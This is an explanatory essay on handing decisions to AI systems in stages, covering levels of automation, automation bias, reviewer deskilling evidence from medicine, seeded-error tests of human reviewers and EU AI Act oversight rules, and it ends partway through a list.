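# Handing decisions to AI in stages: criteria based on human oversight and institutional readiness

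## What is delegated, and how levels of automation describe it

Staged delegation means giving an automated system authority over a class of decisions in steps, each wider than the last, with conditions to meet before each step. Examples come from medicine, road transport, aviation, defence, welfare administration and software. Choosing the conditions is hard because an organisation has to judge how often the system errs, whether its own staff would catch the errors, and whether it could then correct or withdraw the system.

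In a simple case, a shop uses a program to read refund requests and propose whether to pay or refuse each one. At first, a clerk approves every proposal before the shop pays any money. This is prior review, often called "human in the loop". The program may influence the clerk, but it has no decision authority, which is the power to make a decision take effect without another party's approval.

Next the shop lets the program pay on its own after a ten-minute delay, while the clerk watches the queue and can stop any payment. In this arrangement, called live supervision or "human on the loop", the program has the authority to act and the clerk keeps a veto. The clerk still reads the same requests, but payments no longer wait for approval, so they all go through when the clerk is at lunch.

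Then the shop drops the delay, and the clerk reads the day's decisions in the evening. Under this later review of every case, the clerk can no longer veto a decision before it takes effect. The clerk can still pay a customer whom the program wrongly refused, or ask an overpaid customer to return the money, though the customer may decline. Finally, the shop has the clerk check only one decision in twenty. The other nineteen stand unless somebody complains, and people who received money they were not owed rarely do. Under this later review of a sample, the clerk is mostly judging the program rather than individual refunds. The useful power is then to have the program changed or switched off, if the shop has given the clerk that power.

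An institution can also give a program more authority by widening the range of cases it handles. The shop might keep the same kind of review and let the program handle refunds under £20, then under £200, then disputes over faulty goods. On either route, a gate consists of the conditions for moving to the next stage and the approval that somebody must give. Demotion means returning the system to an earlier stage after poor results or a change in circumstances. The recipient institution, here the shop, puts the system into use and is responsible for the decisions, even if it bought the program from someone else.

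Authority can shift to a system without anyone approving the change. A clerk with four hundred proposals to clear before closing time may click through them without review. Howarth (2026), in *Judgment Preservation in Augmented Intelligence Systems*, calls this shift authority creep. Staff routinely defer to advisory outputs, managers redesign the work around them, and the outputs become rules of action while humans remain responsible on paper. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. This bias also undermines the concordance rate, the share of cases in which the system's decision matches the human reviewer's, which is the figure a shop would most naturally use to justify the next stage. A concordance rate of 98% could mean that the program is nearly always right, but it could equally mean that the clerk has stopped reading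 the proposals.

### The ten-level scale

For decades, engineers have described such divisions of work using levels of automation, which are steps on a scale from all-human to all-machine. The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles with sensors and mechanical arms. Neither "manual" nor "automatic" is a good description of some systems, such as an experimental one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the same period. Its operator could record a short routine for taking a nut off a bolt. The computer gripped the nut, turned it, pulled, and measured the resistance to check whether the nut had come free. If it had not, the computer turned it again. The operator could take back control at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

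The wording of the scale changed somewhat over the years. The table paraphrases the version that Sheridan and two colleagues published in 2000, and illustrates each level with the example of a refund desk.

| Level | Division of work | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything | The clerk has no program |
| 2 | The machine lists all the options | The program lists full refund, part refund, exchange, refusal |
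| 3 | The machine narrows the options to a few | The program removes options that shop policy rules out |
| 4 | The machine suggests one option | The program recommends a refund; the clerk decides and pays |
| 5 | The machine carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The clerk clicks "approve" and the program pays |
| 6 | The machine allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The program pays after ten minutes unless the clerk stops it |
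| 7 | The machine acts, then always informs the person | The program pays and reports each payment |
| 8 | The machine acts, and informs the person only if asked | The clerk can look up any payment |
| 9 | The machine acts, and informs the person only if it selects the case for reporting | The program flags payments that it classes as unusual |
| 10 | The machine decides and acts without regard to the person | The program pays and no clerk has any part in it |

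Decision authority passes from the person to the machine between levels 5 and 6. Levels 2 to 5 are forms of prior review, and level 6 is live supervision with a time limit. From level 7 upwards, the machine has the authority, and the levels differ only in what the person is told about its use.

That makes the upper levels a poor guide to review. At level 7 the machine always sends a report, but the definition doesn't require anyone to read it, so a shop is at level 7 whether its clerk checks every payment each evening or never opens the reports. No level describes random sampling. The closest are level 8, where the clerk chooses which cases to look up, and level 9, where the program chooses which to report. Level 9 is much less useful to the shop, because a program that misses a fraud will usually fail to flag it as well.

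### Four functions, four levels

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the single scale into four, one for each function a system can perform: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree.

When a customer claims that a kettle arrived broken, for example, the program fetches the order, the courier's delivery scan, the customer's photographs and the record of past claims without anyone requesting them, so acquisition is highly automated. Analysis is partly automated, because the program computes a fraud score but the clerk looks at the photographs. The choice of remedy is automated at level 3, because the program only removes the remedies that shop policy rules out and the clerk picks one of the rest. The program then pays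 the money, writes to the customer and corrects the stock count, so action is almost fully automatic.

Suppose a second shop reverses this arrangement. Its clerk gathers the documents and types them in, the program picks the remedy, and the clerk then enters the payment in a separate banking system. Describing each shop's automation with a single number would hide how differently the two fail. In the second shop, a bad choice by the program still has to pass through a person who handled the documents and makes the payment. In the first, the clerk has full authority over the choice but depends on what the program fetched. If the courier's scan is missing because of a software fault, the clerk may never learn that the scan existed, so reviewing the decision before it takes effect offers little protection against an error made two functions earlier.

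Parasuraman and his co-authors offered the model as an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. Their main criterion was the effect on human performance, since automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. The secondary criteria were the reliability of the automation and the severity of bad outcomes. A gate could use these criteria, but the model includes no thresholds and no one responsible for applying them.

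### What the scales leave out

Both schemes describe how work is divided at one moment, but neither gives a rule for changing that division. A manager using either one to run the refund desk would still have to decide how many correct proposals are enough to go from level 5 to level 6, who signs off on the change, and what result sends the program back to level 5. The manager would also have to work out how many payments one clerk can watch before the veto becomes a formality, and who hears an appeal from a customer wrongly refused at level 8.

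Sheridan wrote in 2018 that the levels of automation were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation", as Canellas and Haga (2020) report in a critique of the levels used for automated vehicles. In the same year David Kaber, an engineer who had helped to develop a later set of levels, opened a special journal issue on the subject by setting out the conceptual objections to them. One objection, as summarised in EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, is that levels do not identify who is responsible for a system's outcomes. In a commentary in that issue, Sheridan doubted that dividing work between people and machines could become a science, and expected it to remain a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error". Staged delegation is one way to organise that trial and error, provided that someone has decided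 beforehand what counts as an error and who may stop the trial.

Howarth separates capability, meaning what a system can do under specified conditions, from authority, meaning when and under whose responsibility it may act on that ability. A program may be good at sorting claims but unfit to refuse them, so its level of automation should not be read as a measure of how good it is. Other writers have since proposed levels for driving and for AI in aviation. For AI agents, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a deliberate design decision that developers can make separately from capability.

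### The dispute over levels

Some critics want to drop levels altogether. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop trying to define levels of autonomy and develop a different reference framework. The Board argued that levels focus designers on the computer, when the difficult part of the design is the collaboration between the computer and the person supervising it. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), by Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, starts from the Board's report. Three of the myths it describes are that autonomy has a single dimension, that it comes in clearly separated levels, and that full autonomy, once achieved, removes the need for human collaboration. A designer who pictures autonomy as a series of steps, with people needed less at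 each one, is likely to believe all three.

Some airlines found levels of automation hard to apply in practice. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) quotes a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on how airlines had taught pilots to manage automation. Several began with a strict hierarchy of levels, but concluded with experience that they had assumed "a linear hierarchy that does not exist". Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management computer on and off separately, in combinations that no single ranking can order. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. Jamieson also describes a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, where a speaker whose technical group had studied the levels over five or six meetings asked whether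 anyone present found them useful, and nobody did.

A higher level of automation should have predictable effects on the people involved if levels are to help anyone decide how far to automate. Christopher Wickens, who helped develop the four-function model, and several colleagues believe that it does, and they call the pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. More automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but people cope worse when the automation fails because they have lost track of what the system was doing. Wickens and colleagues found this trade-off in a 2014 analysis of 18 experiments.

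This result would be a problem for staged delegation, because each stage would look better than the last on routine measures while reviewers became less able to step in when something went wrong. Whether it holds for professionals is disputed. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that those four do not agree. Among air traffic controllers, the degree of automation had no relation to any of the six outcomes measured. In a study of military personnel routing unmanned aircraft, routine performance fell as automation rose, the reverse of the prediction. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full simulator, more automation made no difference to task performance or workload, and the operators' awareness of the situation improved.

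Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), conceded the shortage of real operators but criticised the nuclear experiment. The automation was a computerised procedure guide. In the failure scenarios a valve in the plant stuck but the guide kept working correctly, so the operators never had to cope with a failure of the automation itself. The awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings mattered, but it should have measured whether they knew the current readings. With eight crews in each condition, the study may have been too small to detect a difference, and it had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance under failure. The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt further out of the loop as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the question remains open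 for complex workplaces.

The objection about the valve matters most for anyone designing a gate. A refund clerk's skill with angry customers and lost parcels does not show that the clerk would notice if the program began to misread receipts. Only errors by the program can test that. Until there are more experiments of this kind with working professionals, an organisation cannot infer from the level of automation whether its reviewers will perform well or badly.

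Critics of levels of automation tend to attack a stronger claim than defenders make. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that the trade-off model could meet Kaber's doubts about its usefulness in design if researchers simplified some parts and elaborated others. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber himself defended levels as handy and said designers should keep them until they had a replacement. He wanted the levels described in finer detail. The critics answered that after 65 years of unreliable predictions, more detail was unlikely to help. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, then sorted the rival methods by when a project needs them. He placed the original levels at the concept stage, for listing feasible divisions of work, and assigned most of the later work to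 other methods. Mica Endsley, who had developed levels with Kaber in the 1990s, likewise kept them as one variable in a wider model of how people oversee automated systems.

Most of the criticism of levels of automation does not apply when they are used only to describe what is delegated. The label "Level 6, for refunds under £20" concisely describes what a shop proposes to do, and both a manager and a regulator can check whether the shop is doing it. The decision to allow it has to be justified separately.

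### Four kinds of condition

Those reasons fall under four headings, which the cases in later sections meet to very different degrees.

System performance is how often the system errs, and on what, in the setting where it will act. An error rate means little until someone specifies which cases it covers. For example, a program's excellent record on late parcels doesn't show how well it would handle allegations of fraud. Howarth calls such a limit on cases a bounded capability envelope, which states the type of task, the context of use, the stakes, the range of permitted actions and the uses that remain unauthorised. The institution should also record what evidence supports use within the envelope and what would trigger a new evaluation.

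How much harm an error does and whether anyone can reverse it in time determine which kinds of review are worth having. Later review protects people only from errors that the institution can still correct. Live supervision protects them only if the error develops slowly enough for the supervisor to react. Harm also depends on scale, since a program can repeat a trivial mistake, such as a wrong refund of £15, ten thousand times before the evening check.

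Oversight maturity is how reliably the assigned people detect and correct the system's errors, given their skill, time, information and power to intervene. A policy that promises "human oversight" is not evidence of it. Howarth asks that overseers have a clear role, enough knowledge of the field to recognise a mismatch, and what he calls intervention reality, meaning that they can actually pause, override or escalate without being punished for slowing the work. A clerk whose bonus depends on requests cleared per hour has a reason not to stop the system, even when a stop button is available.

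Institutional readiness concerns the organisation around the clerk: its legal authority, staff, records, appeal routes and ability to stop or reverse the system. For the shop, this includes whether anyone can switch the program off on a Saturday night, whether enough people still know how to process refunds by hand, and whether a fault discovered in March can be traced to every customer it has affected since January. Howarth warns that technically rich logs can still be useless for this purpose if nobody can reconstruct from them how an output became an action or where the delegation went wrong.

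Low stakes can justify relaxing the other requirements, so a shop need not prepare for £5 refunds as thoroughly as a hospital prepares for prescriptions. High performance is a weaker reason to relax them. If the performance figures turn out to be wrong, the shop will need to switch the system off, and it will be too late to start hiring clerks to take over.

### How much a clean record proves

Performance is the easiest of the four to put into numbers, but people often overrate a run without errors. The rule of three corrects for this. If *n* independent cases show no error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*.

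The derivation takes a few lines. Let *p* be the true probability of an error in any one case. The probability that a single case goes well is 1 − *p*, and the probability that *n* independent cases all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3.00. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

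After 300 refunds without a mistake, the shop can put the error rate below about 1%, but it cannot yet rule out three errors in the next 300. The approximation is good at that size (the exact bound is 0.99%) but rough for very small samples. Ten cases without an error give an exact bound of 26%, while the approximation gives 30%. A single error among the *n* cases raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. The "95%" describes the method, in that any error rate above the bound would produce a run with no errors less than one time in twenty.

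The rule rests on assumptions that real trials often break. The cases must be independent, but 300 claims about one faulty batch of kettles are closer to one case repeated 300 times. The cases must also resemble future ones, and the program must stay the same, so strictly the count starts again after a software update. An average also hides how well the program handles rare types of case. If only five of the 300 requests were attempted frauds, the bound on the error rate for frauds is 45%, however low the bound is for all 300.

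Testing many programs can also make an unreliable one look reliable. A program that errs in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 cases without a mistake. If a shop tests twenty such programs, there is a 63% chance that at least one will make no mistakes, and the shop will be tempted to buy that one.

The formula also assumes that reviewers notice every error. Suppose they catch only a fraction *d* of the errors, independently from case to case. The chance of seeing no error in *n* cases is then (1 − *dp*)^*n*, and the bound becomes 3/(*dn*), which a shop cannot calculate without measuring *d*. If clerks catch half of the program's mistakes, 300 apparently clean refunds support a bound of 2%, and if they catch one in ten, a bound of 10%.

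For rare and serious errors, the number of cases needed soon becomes impractical. To show that the error rate is below one in a million, an organisation would need about three million independent cases without a mistake, all checked by reviewers who miss no errors.

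## How well people oversee automated systems, and how to test it

The share of errors that reviewers catch can change over time, because automating a job changes the people who used to do it. The classic account of this problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is about industrial plants and includes some examples from aircraft cockpits.

The argument starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and so automates as much of the job as possible, leaving them the tasks that proved too hard to automate. The operators then have to monitor whether the machine is working and take over when it isn't.

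Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting in a few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a novice again. Knowledge fades too, because people recall quickly what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to work this out, but somebody responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. The alarm also means that something has probably already gone wrong, so operators whose skills have faded must handle a harder task than usual.

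Laboratory studies of vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot sustain visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Keeping a log is a traditional way to hold operators' attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Checking a computer's decisions can also be what Bainbridge called "an impossible task". If the computer decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. And if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, human judgement is a poor standard to check it against.

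Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand briefly each shift, or having them practice on simulators if that is impractical. Training for extreme situations should concentrate on general strategies instead of set responses, because simulators cannot reproduce unforeseen faults. If a failure develops within seconds, a person cannot help, so the plant needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

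Loss of practice is a problem for a plan that relies on human overseers at every stage. A clerk who has decided refunds by hand for ten years starts prior review with that experience fresh. By the time the same clerk is checking one decision in twenty, the experience may be several years old, and a newer colleague may never have decided a refund alone. Bainbridge anticipated this problem in the early 1980s, when former manual operators were monitoring automated plants with skills that their successors could not be expected to have. A good test result at the first stage is therefore weak evidence about reviewers at the last. Demotion to an earlier stage also becomes harder as the plan advances, because it returns work to people who have had less practice at it.

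Some of the argument applies poorly to office decisions. Refund requests, for example, are separate cases, so the clerk has no running process to keep in mind and can spend ten minutes on a difficult request. The paper also doesn't estimate how quickly skills fade or how many errors result.

### Routine performance and breakdowns

The 2014 analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, which found the lumberjack effect, comes closer to an estimate. Because few of the experiments reported effect sizes, the analysis used rank correlations, which range from +1 if performance consistently improved as automation increased to −1 if it consistently got worse. The average was +0.51 across the 16 experiments that measured routine performance. In nine experiments the automation also broke down completely, and the average when participants had to do the task by hand was −0.34.

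The pattern was stronger in the six experiments where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. The correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, although few of the six measured performance after a breakdown. If that result holds, reviewers' ability to handle breakdowns may fall most when a program starts recommending what to do. At the refund desk, this happens at level 4 of the ten-level scale, two levels before the program has any decision authority. An institution that starts testing its reviewers only when it hands over authority could therefore be too late.

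A rank correlation gives the direction of an effect but not its size, so none of these figures shows how many more errors people made. A complete breakdown is also easier to notice than a wrong answer. For example, a refund program that misreads receipts keeps producing proposals that look normal, so the clerk gets no signal to take over. None of the experiments gave participants prior practice with automation that failed, although such practice is known to affect performance.

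### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known evidence on professionals losing skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancerous. Software can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, the most common type of precancerous growth.

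*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared detection rates at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced AI software in late 2021. The software was switched on or off according to the date, and the study looked mainly at examinations done without it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the difference.

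With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 22.4% without it in the same period. Their detection rate before the AI was introduced was higher than both, although the difference between that earlier rate and the rate with AI was not statistically significant after adjustment. An institution that never measured its staff before introducing a system could compare only the later rates, and could easily mistake a loss of skill for a benefit of the system.

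The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra workload could explain the result. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thought that differences between the patients in the two periods probably remained after adjustment. Zhou also noted that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed.

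A later trial in Norway did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which does not require a laboratory result. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3%. After adjustment, neither group's rate differed significantly between the periods before and after AI use.

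The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill disappears once the AI is gone. If so, people would recover their ability when demotion of the AI returned the work to them, but the loss would persist while they were overseeing the system in use. The Norwegian trial had no comparison group that never used AI, and some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the final period.

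Both studies measured how well doctors find growths unaided, not how well they correct the software. The two abilities are related, since only a doctor who is still searching will find a growth that the software has missed. There is still little evidence on this kind of skill loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence, the Polish one.

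### Professionals given wrong advice

Experiments with planted or naturally occurring errors test oversight more directly. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 radiologists in the United States diagnosed 20 real cases from short descriptions and scans. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with advice from GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI. The advice was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice.

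When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw the plain answer gave the same wrong diagnosis in 25% to 31% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was also wrong. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning did so in 30% of cases. Among those who saw a list of alternative diagnoses, 63% to 80% gave the wrong diagnosis at the top of it. The list may have made the radiologists feel that the options were complete, even though seeing alternatives might be expected to make them think more widely.

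Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot errors. The comparison with the list supports this, but the comparison with the plain answer does not, since doctors who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw the plain answer. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). Part of that gain may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a plain answer. In cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage.

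These percentages rest on few errors, since GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format. Some radiologists would have made the same mistakes without it. GPT-4 also erred far more often than a system good enough to deploy would. If people grow less careful as errors become rarer, as Bainbridge's account of vigilance suggests, the study overstates how well they would oversee such a system at work.

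Another trial isolated the effect of bad advice by giving one group good advice and the other bad. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers had inserted serious errors into its suggestions. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted it, and those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Bad advice had this effect even though all the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because it had no untrained group.

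The problem also occurs outside medicine. EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, reported an experiment in which 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. A reviewer could not have recognised the discrimination in a single case, because it shows up only as a pattern across many, so reviewing each decision before it takes effect, however carefully, is unsuited to catching it.

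People supervising an automated system as it runs can also fail to intervene. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes a Volvo experiment in which almost 30% of people let a partly automated car drive straight into an object on the road.

### What improves oversight

Changing what the screen shows can help people oversee AI. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial from 2026, gave six cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT, to 72 physicians trained in AI use. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light for each case. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning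 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The rating was the average of assessments by three language models from different families, so the physicians were partly relying on more automation. This is useful as long as the models make different mistakes, but when they make the same one, the physician sees a green light next to a wrong answer, which could be worse than seeing no light. The trial also tested the accuracy figure and the lights together, so it can't show which of them helped. The 7.6-point gain was in a reasoning score, which doesn't measure what share of the planted errors the physicians caught.

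Training against automation bias has had mixed results. In some experiments, it reduced how often people carried out a wrong instruction, but not how often they missed a problem that the machine had failed to report. Training did reduce such omissions among student pilots. Holding people accountable for the accuracy of their decisions has also reduced the bias. People appear to learn little from experience alone. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine, which covers EU politics, reported an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how it worked.

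Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally to maintain their skills, which is close to Bainbridge's remedy. This may not be enough on its own, because the doctors in the Polish study regularly worked without AI and their detection rate in those examinations still fell. If AI caused the fall, practice without the system may need to be more frequent, more demanding, or accompanied by feedback on what the person missed.

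### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Institutions rarely run experiments like these on their own staff. More often they measure the override rate, which is the share of the system's decisions that reviewers change. The share they leave unchanged is the concordance rate. A low override rate may mean that the system works well or that reviewers are missing its errors. Physician agreement figures in Utah's pilots of AI prescribing are ambiguous in the same way.

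Two clerks can have the same override rate but miss very different numbers of errors. In a hypothetical example, two shops each have a program that proposes 10,000 refund decisions a month and a clerk who overrides 190 of them (1.9%), all correctly. In the first shop, the program makes 200 errors, so the clerk catches 95% of them and misses ten. In the second, the program makes 1,000 errors, so the clerk catches 19% and misses 810.

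A falling override rate is just as ambiguous, and a high one is also hard to interpret, because a clerk who distrusts the program may be rejecting good proposals. To interpret either rate, the shop needs cases where it already knows the right answer.

### A seeded-error test

A seeded-error test mixes cases with known errors into the ordinary review queue. Airport security services similarly use software to add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The numbers in the following example are invented.

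A shop's program proposes 10,000 refund decisions a month, and a clerk approves or rejects each one before it takes effect. A manager prepares 100 proposals with errors modelled on the program's past mistakes, and 400 that two experienced people have independently confirmed as correct. These 500 test cases look like any others and arrive throughout the month, and the payment software discards them before any money moves. The clerk rejects 70 of the 100 wrong proposals and 20 of the 400 correct ones.

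Hit rate *H* = 70/100 = 70%

False-alarm rate *F* = 20/400 = 5%

The shop needs both figures, because a clerk who rejected everything would have a perfect hit rate. It also needs the program's error rate, *p*, to work out how many errors get through. Suppose a careful audit of a random sample finds that *p* is 2%. The table shows what happens to the month's 10,000 real proposals if the clerk treats them like the test cases.

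| | Clerk rejects | Clerk approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Correct proposals | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 630 | 9,370 | 10,000 |

Sixty wrong decisions take effect each month. In general, the number of errors that pass is *Np*(1 − *H*), where *N* is the number of proposals. If the volume rises to 100,000 and nothing else changes, 600 errors pass. But the clerk would have less time for each case, so the hit rate would probably fall and more errors would pass. Only 140 of the 630 rejections, or 22%, are errors by the program, and somebody has to sort out the other 490, which are false alarms.

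The clerk's hit rate can also be used to adjust the rule of three for missed errors, because it is an estimate of *d*, the fraction of errors that reviewers notice. If *d* is 70%, a run of 300 refunds in which the clerk notices no errors supports an upper bound of about 1.4% on the program's error rate, compared with 1% if the clerk missed nothing.

Once the shop knows *H* and *F*, the override rate becomes more informative. Rejections consist of errors caught and false alarms, so the override rate is *R* = *pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*. Solving for the program's error rate gives

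*p* = (*R* − *F*)/(*H* − *F*)

With an override rate of 6.3%, the formula gives an error rate of 0.013/0.65, or 2%, which matches the audit. But the result is sensitive to small mistakes in the inputs. If the true false-alarm rate were 4% instead of 5%, the same override rate would imply that the program errs in about 3.5% of cases. The formula is useful for spotting possible problems between audits, but it is a poor substitute for an audit.

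The test has a margin of error. If the clerk catches 70 of 100 seeded errors, the true hit rate could be from about 60% to 78%, so between 44 and 79 errors might pass each month. If the clerk caught seven of only ten seeded errors, the range would be 35% to 93%, which is too wide to base a decision on. The overall rate can also hide a weakness with one type of error. If 80 of the 100 seeded errors were wrong sums and 20 were frauds, the clerk could catch 66 of the sums but only four of the frauds, missing 80% of the frauds while still catching 70% of errors overall.

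To use the test as a pass/fail requirement, the shop has to decide how many missed errors it can accept. If the limit is 30 a month and the program makes 200 errors, the clerk would need to catch at least 85% of them, so a clerk who catches 70% would not pass. The shop could then retrain the clerk, reduce the number of cases or improve the program, and test again.

The kind of review matters as much as the reviewer's skill. If the shop switches to reviewing one decision in twenty after the fact, the sample will include about ten of the 200 errors. The clerk, no less skilled than before, will catch seven of them, and the other 193 will stand. A shop that reviews this way needs a program whose error rate is tolerable without any review.

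A seeded test can be misleading if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, or if staff learn to recognise them. It also covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. Planting errors makes them more common, which may keep the clerk more alert than usual. In the example, the share of wrong proposals in the queue rises from 2% to nearly 3%, a much smaller distortion than in the trial with traffic lights, where half of the recommendations were wrong.

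A related proposal was to keep operators alert by artificially increasing the number of events they had to respond to. Bainbridge warned against doing this by making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. A shop can reduce this risk by telling clerks that test cases exist, keeping the test cases rare, and revealing afterwards which ones were planted. Clerks then know that the program did not make those mistakes, and they get feedback that ordinary review seldom provides.

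### Human Readiness Levels

Readers might expect two published frameworks to supply a pass mark for oversight. One is the Human Readiness Level scale, published as the standard ANSI/HFES 400-2021 by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, an American professional body. It is a counterpart to the technology readiness levels that NASA developed to track how close a technology is to use. Engineers can have working hardware long before they know whether people can operate it, and the scale is meant to show when this is the case. The table paraphrases its nine levels.

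| Level | What the developers have done |
|---|---|
| 1 | Identified basic principles of human behaviour and performance relevant to the system |
| 2 | Defined concepts and guidelines for a design centred on its users |
| 3 | Set requirements for supporting human performance |
| 4 | Compared design ideas through modelling and tests of parts of the task |
| 5 | Evaluated prototypes with people in simulations of parts of the real task |
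| 6 | Demonstrated the mature design in a realistic simulation or the real setting |
| 7 | Tested the design in the operational setting with representative users |
| 8 | Tested and approved the performance of people and the finished system together |
| 9 | Put the system into successful use and monitored how people and system perform together |

Using the upper levels would improve many plans for staged delegation. A company that has tested its program only on stored data, or its review screen only on its own engineers, cannot claim level 7. Level 9 also includes ongoing monitoring, which fits the evidence that skills can change after a system is introduced.

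But the scale describes the kind of testing developers have done and doesn't set a general standard for the result. The definition of level 8, for example, doesn't set the share of errors that users must catch. A level also applies to a system and its design, so a refund program could be rated level 9 at one company and then be used in a shop where a single clerk has four hundred proposals to clear before closing. Each institution that adopts the system would still have to test its own reviewers.

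### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The other framework is the European Union's AI Act, which has legal force. Article 14 applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

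- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

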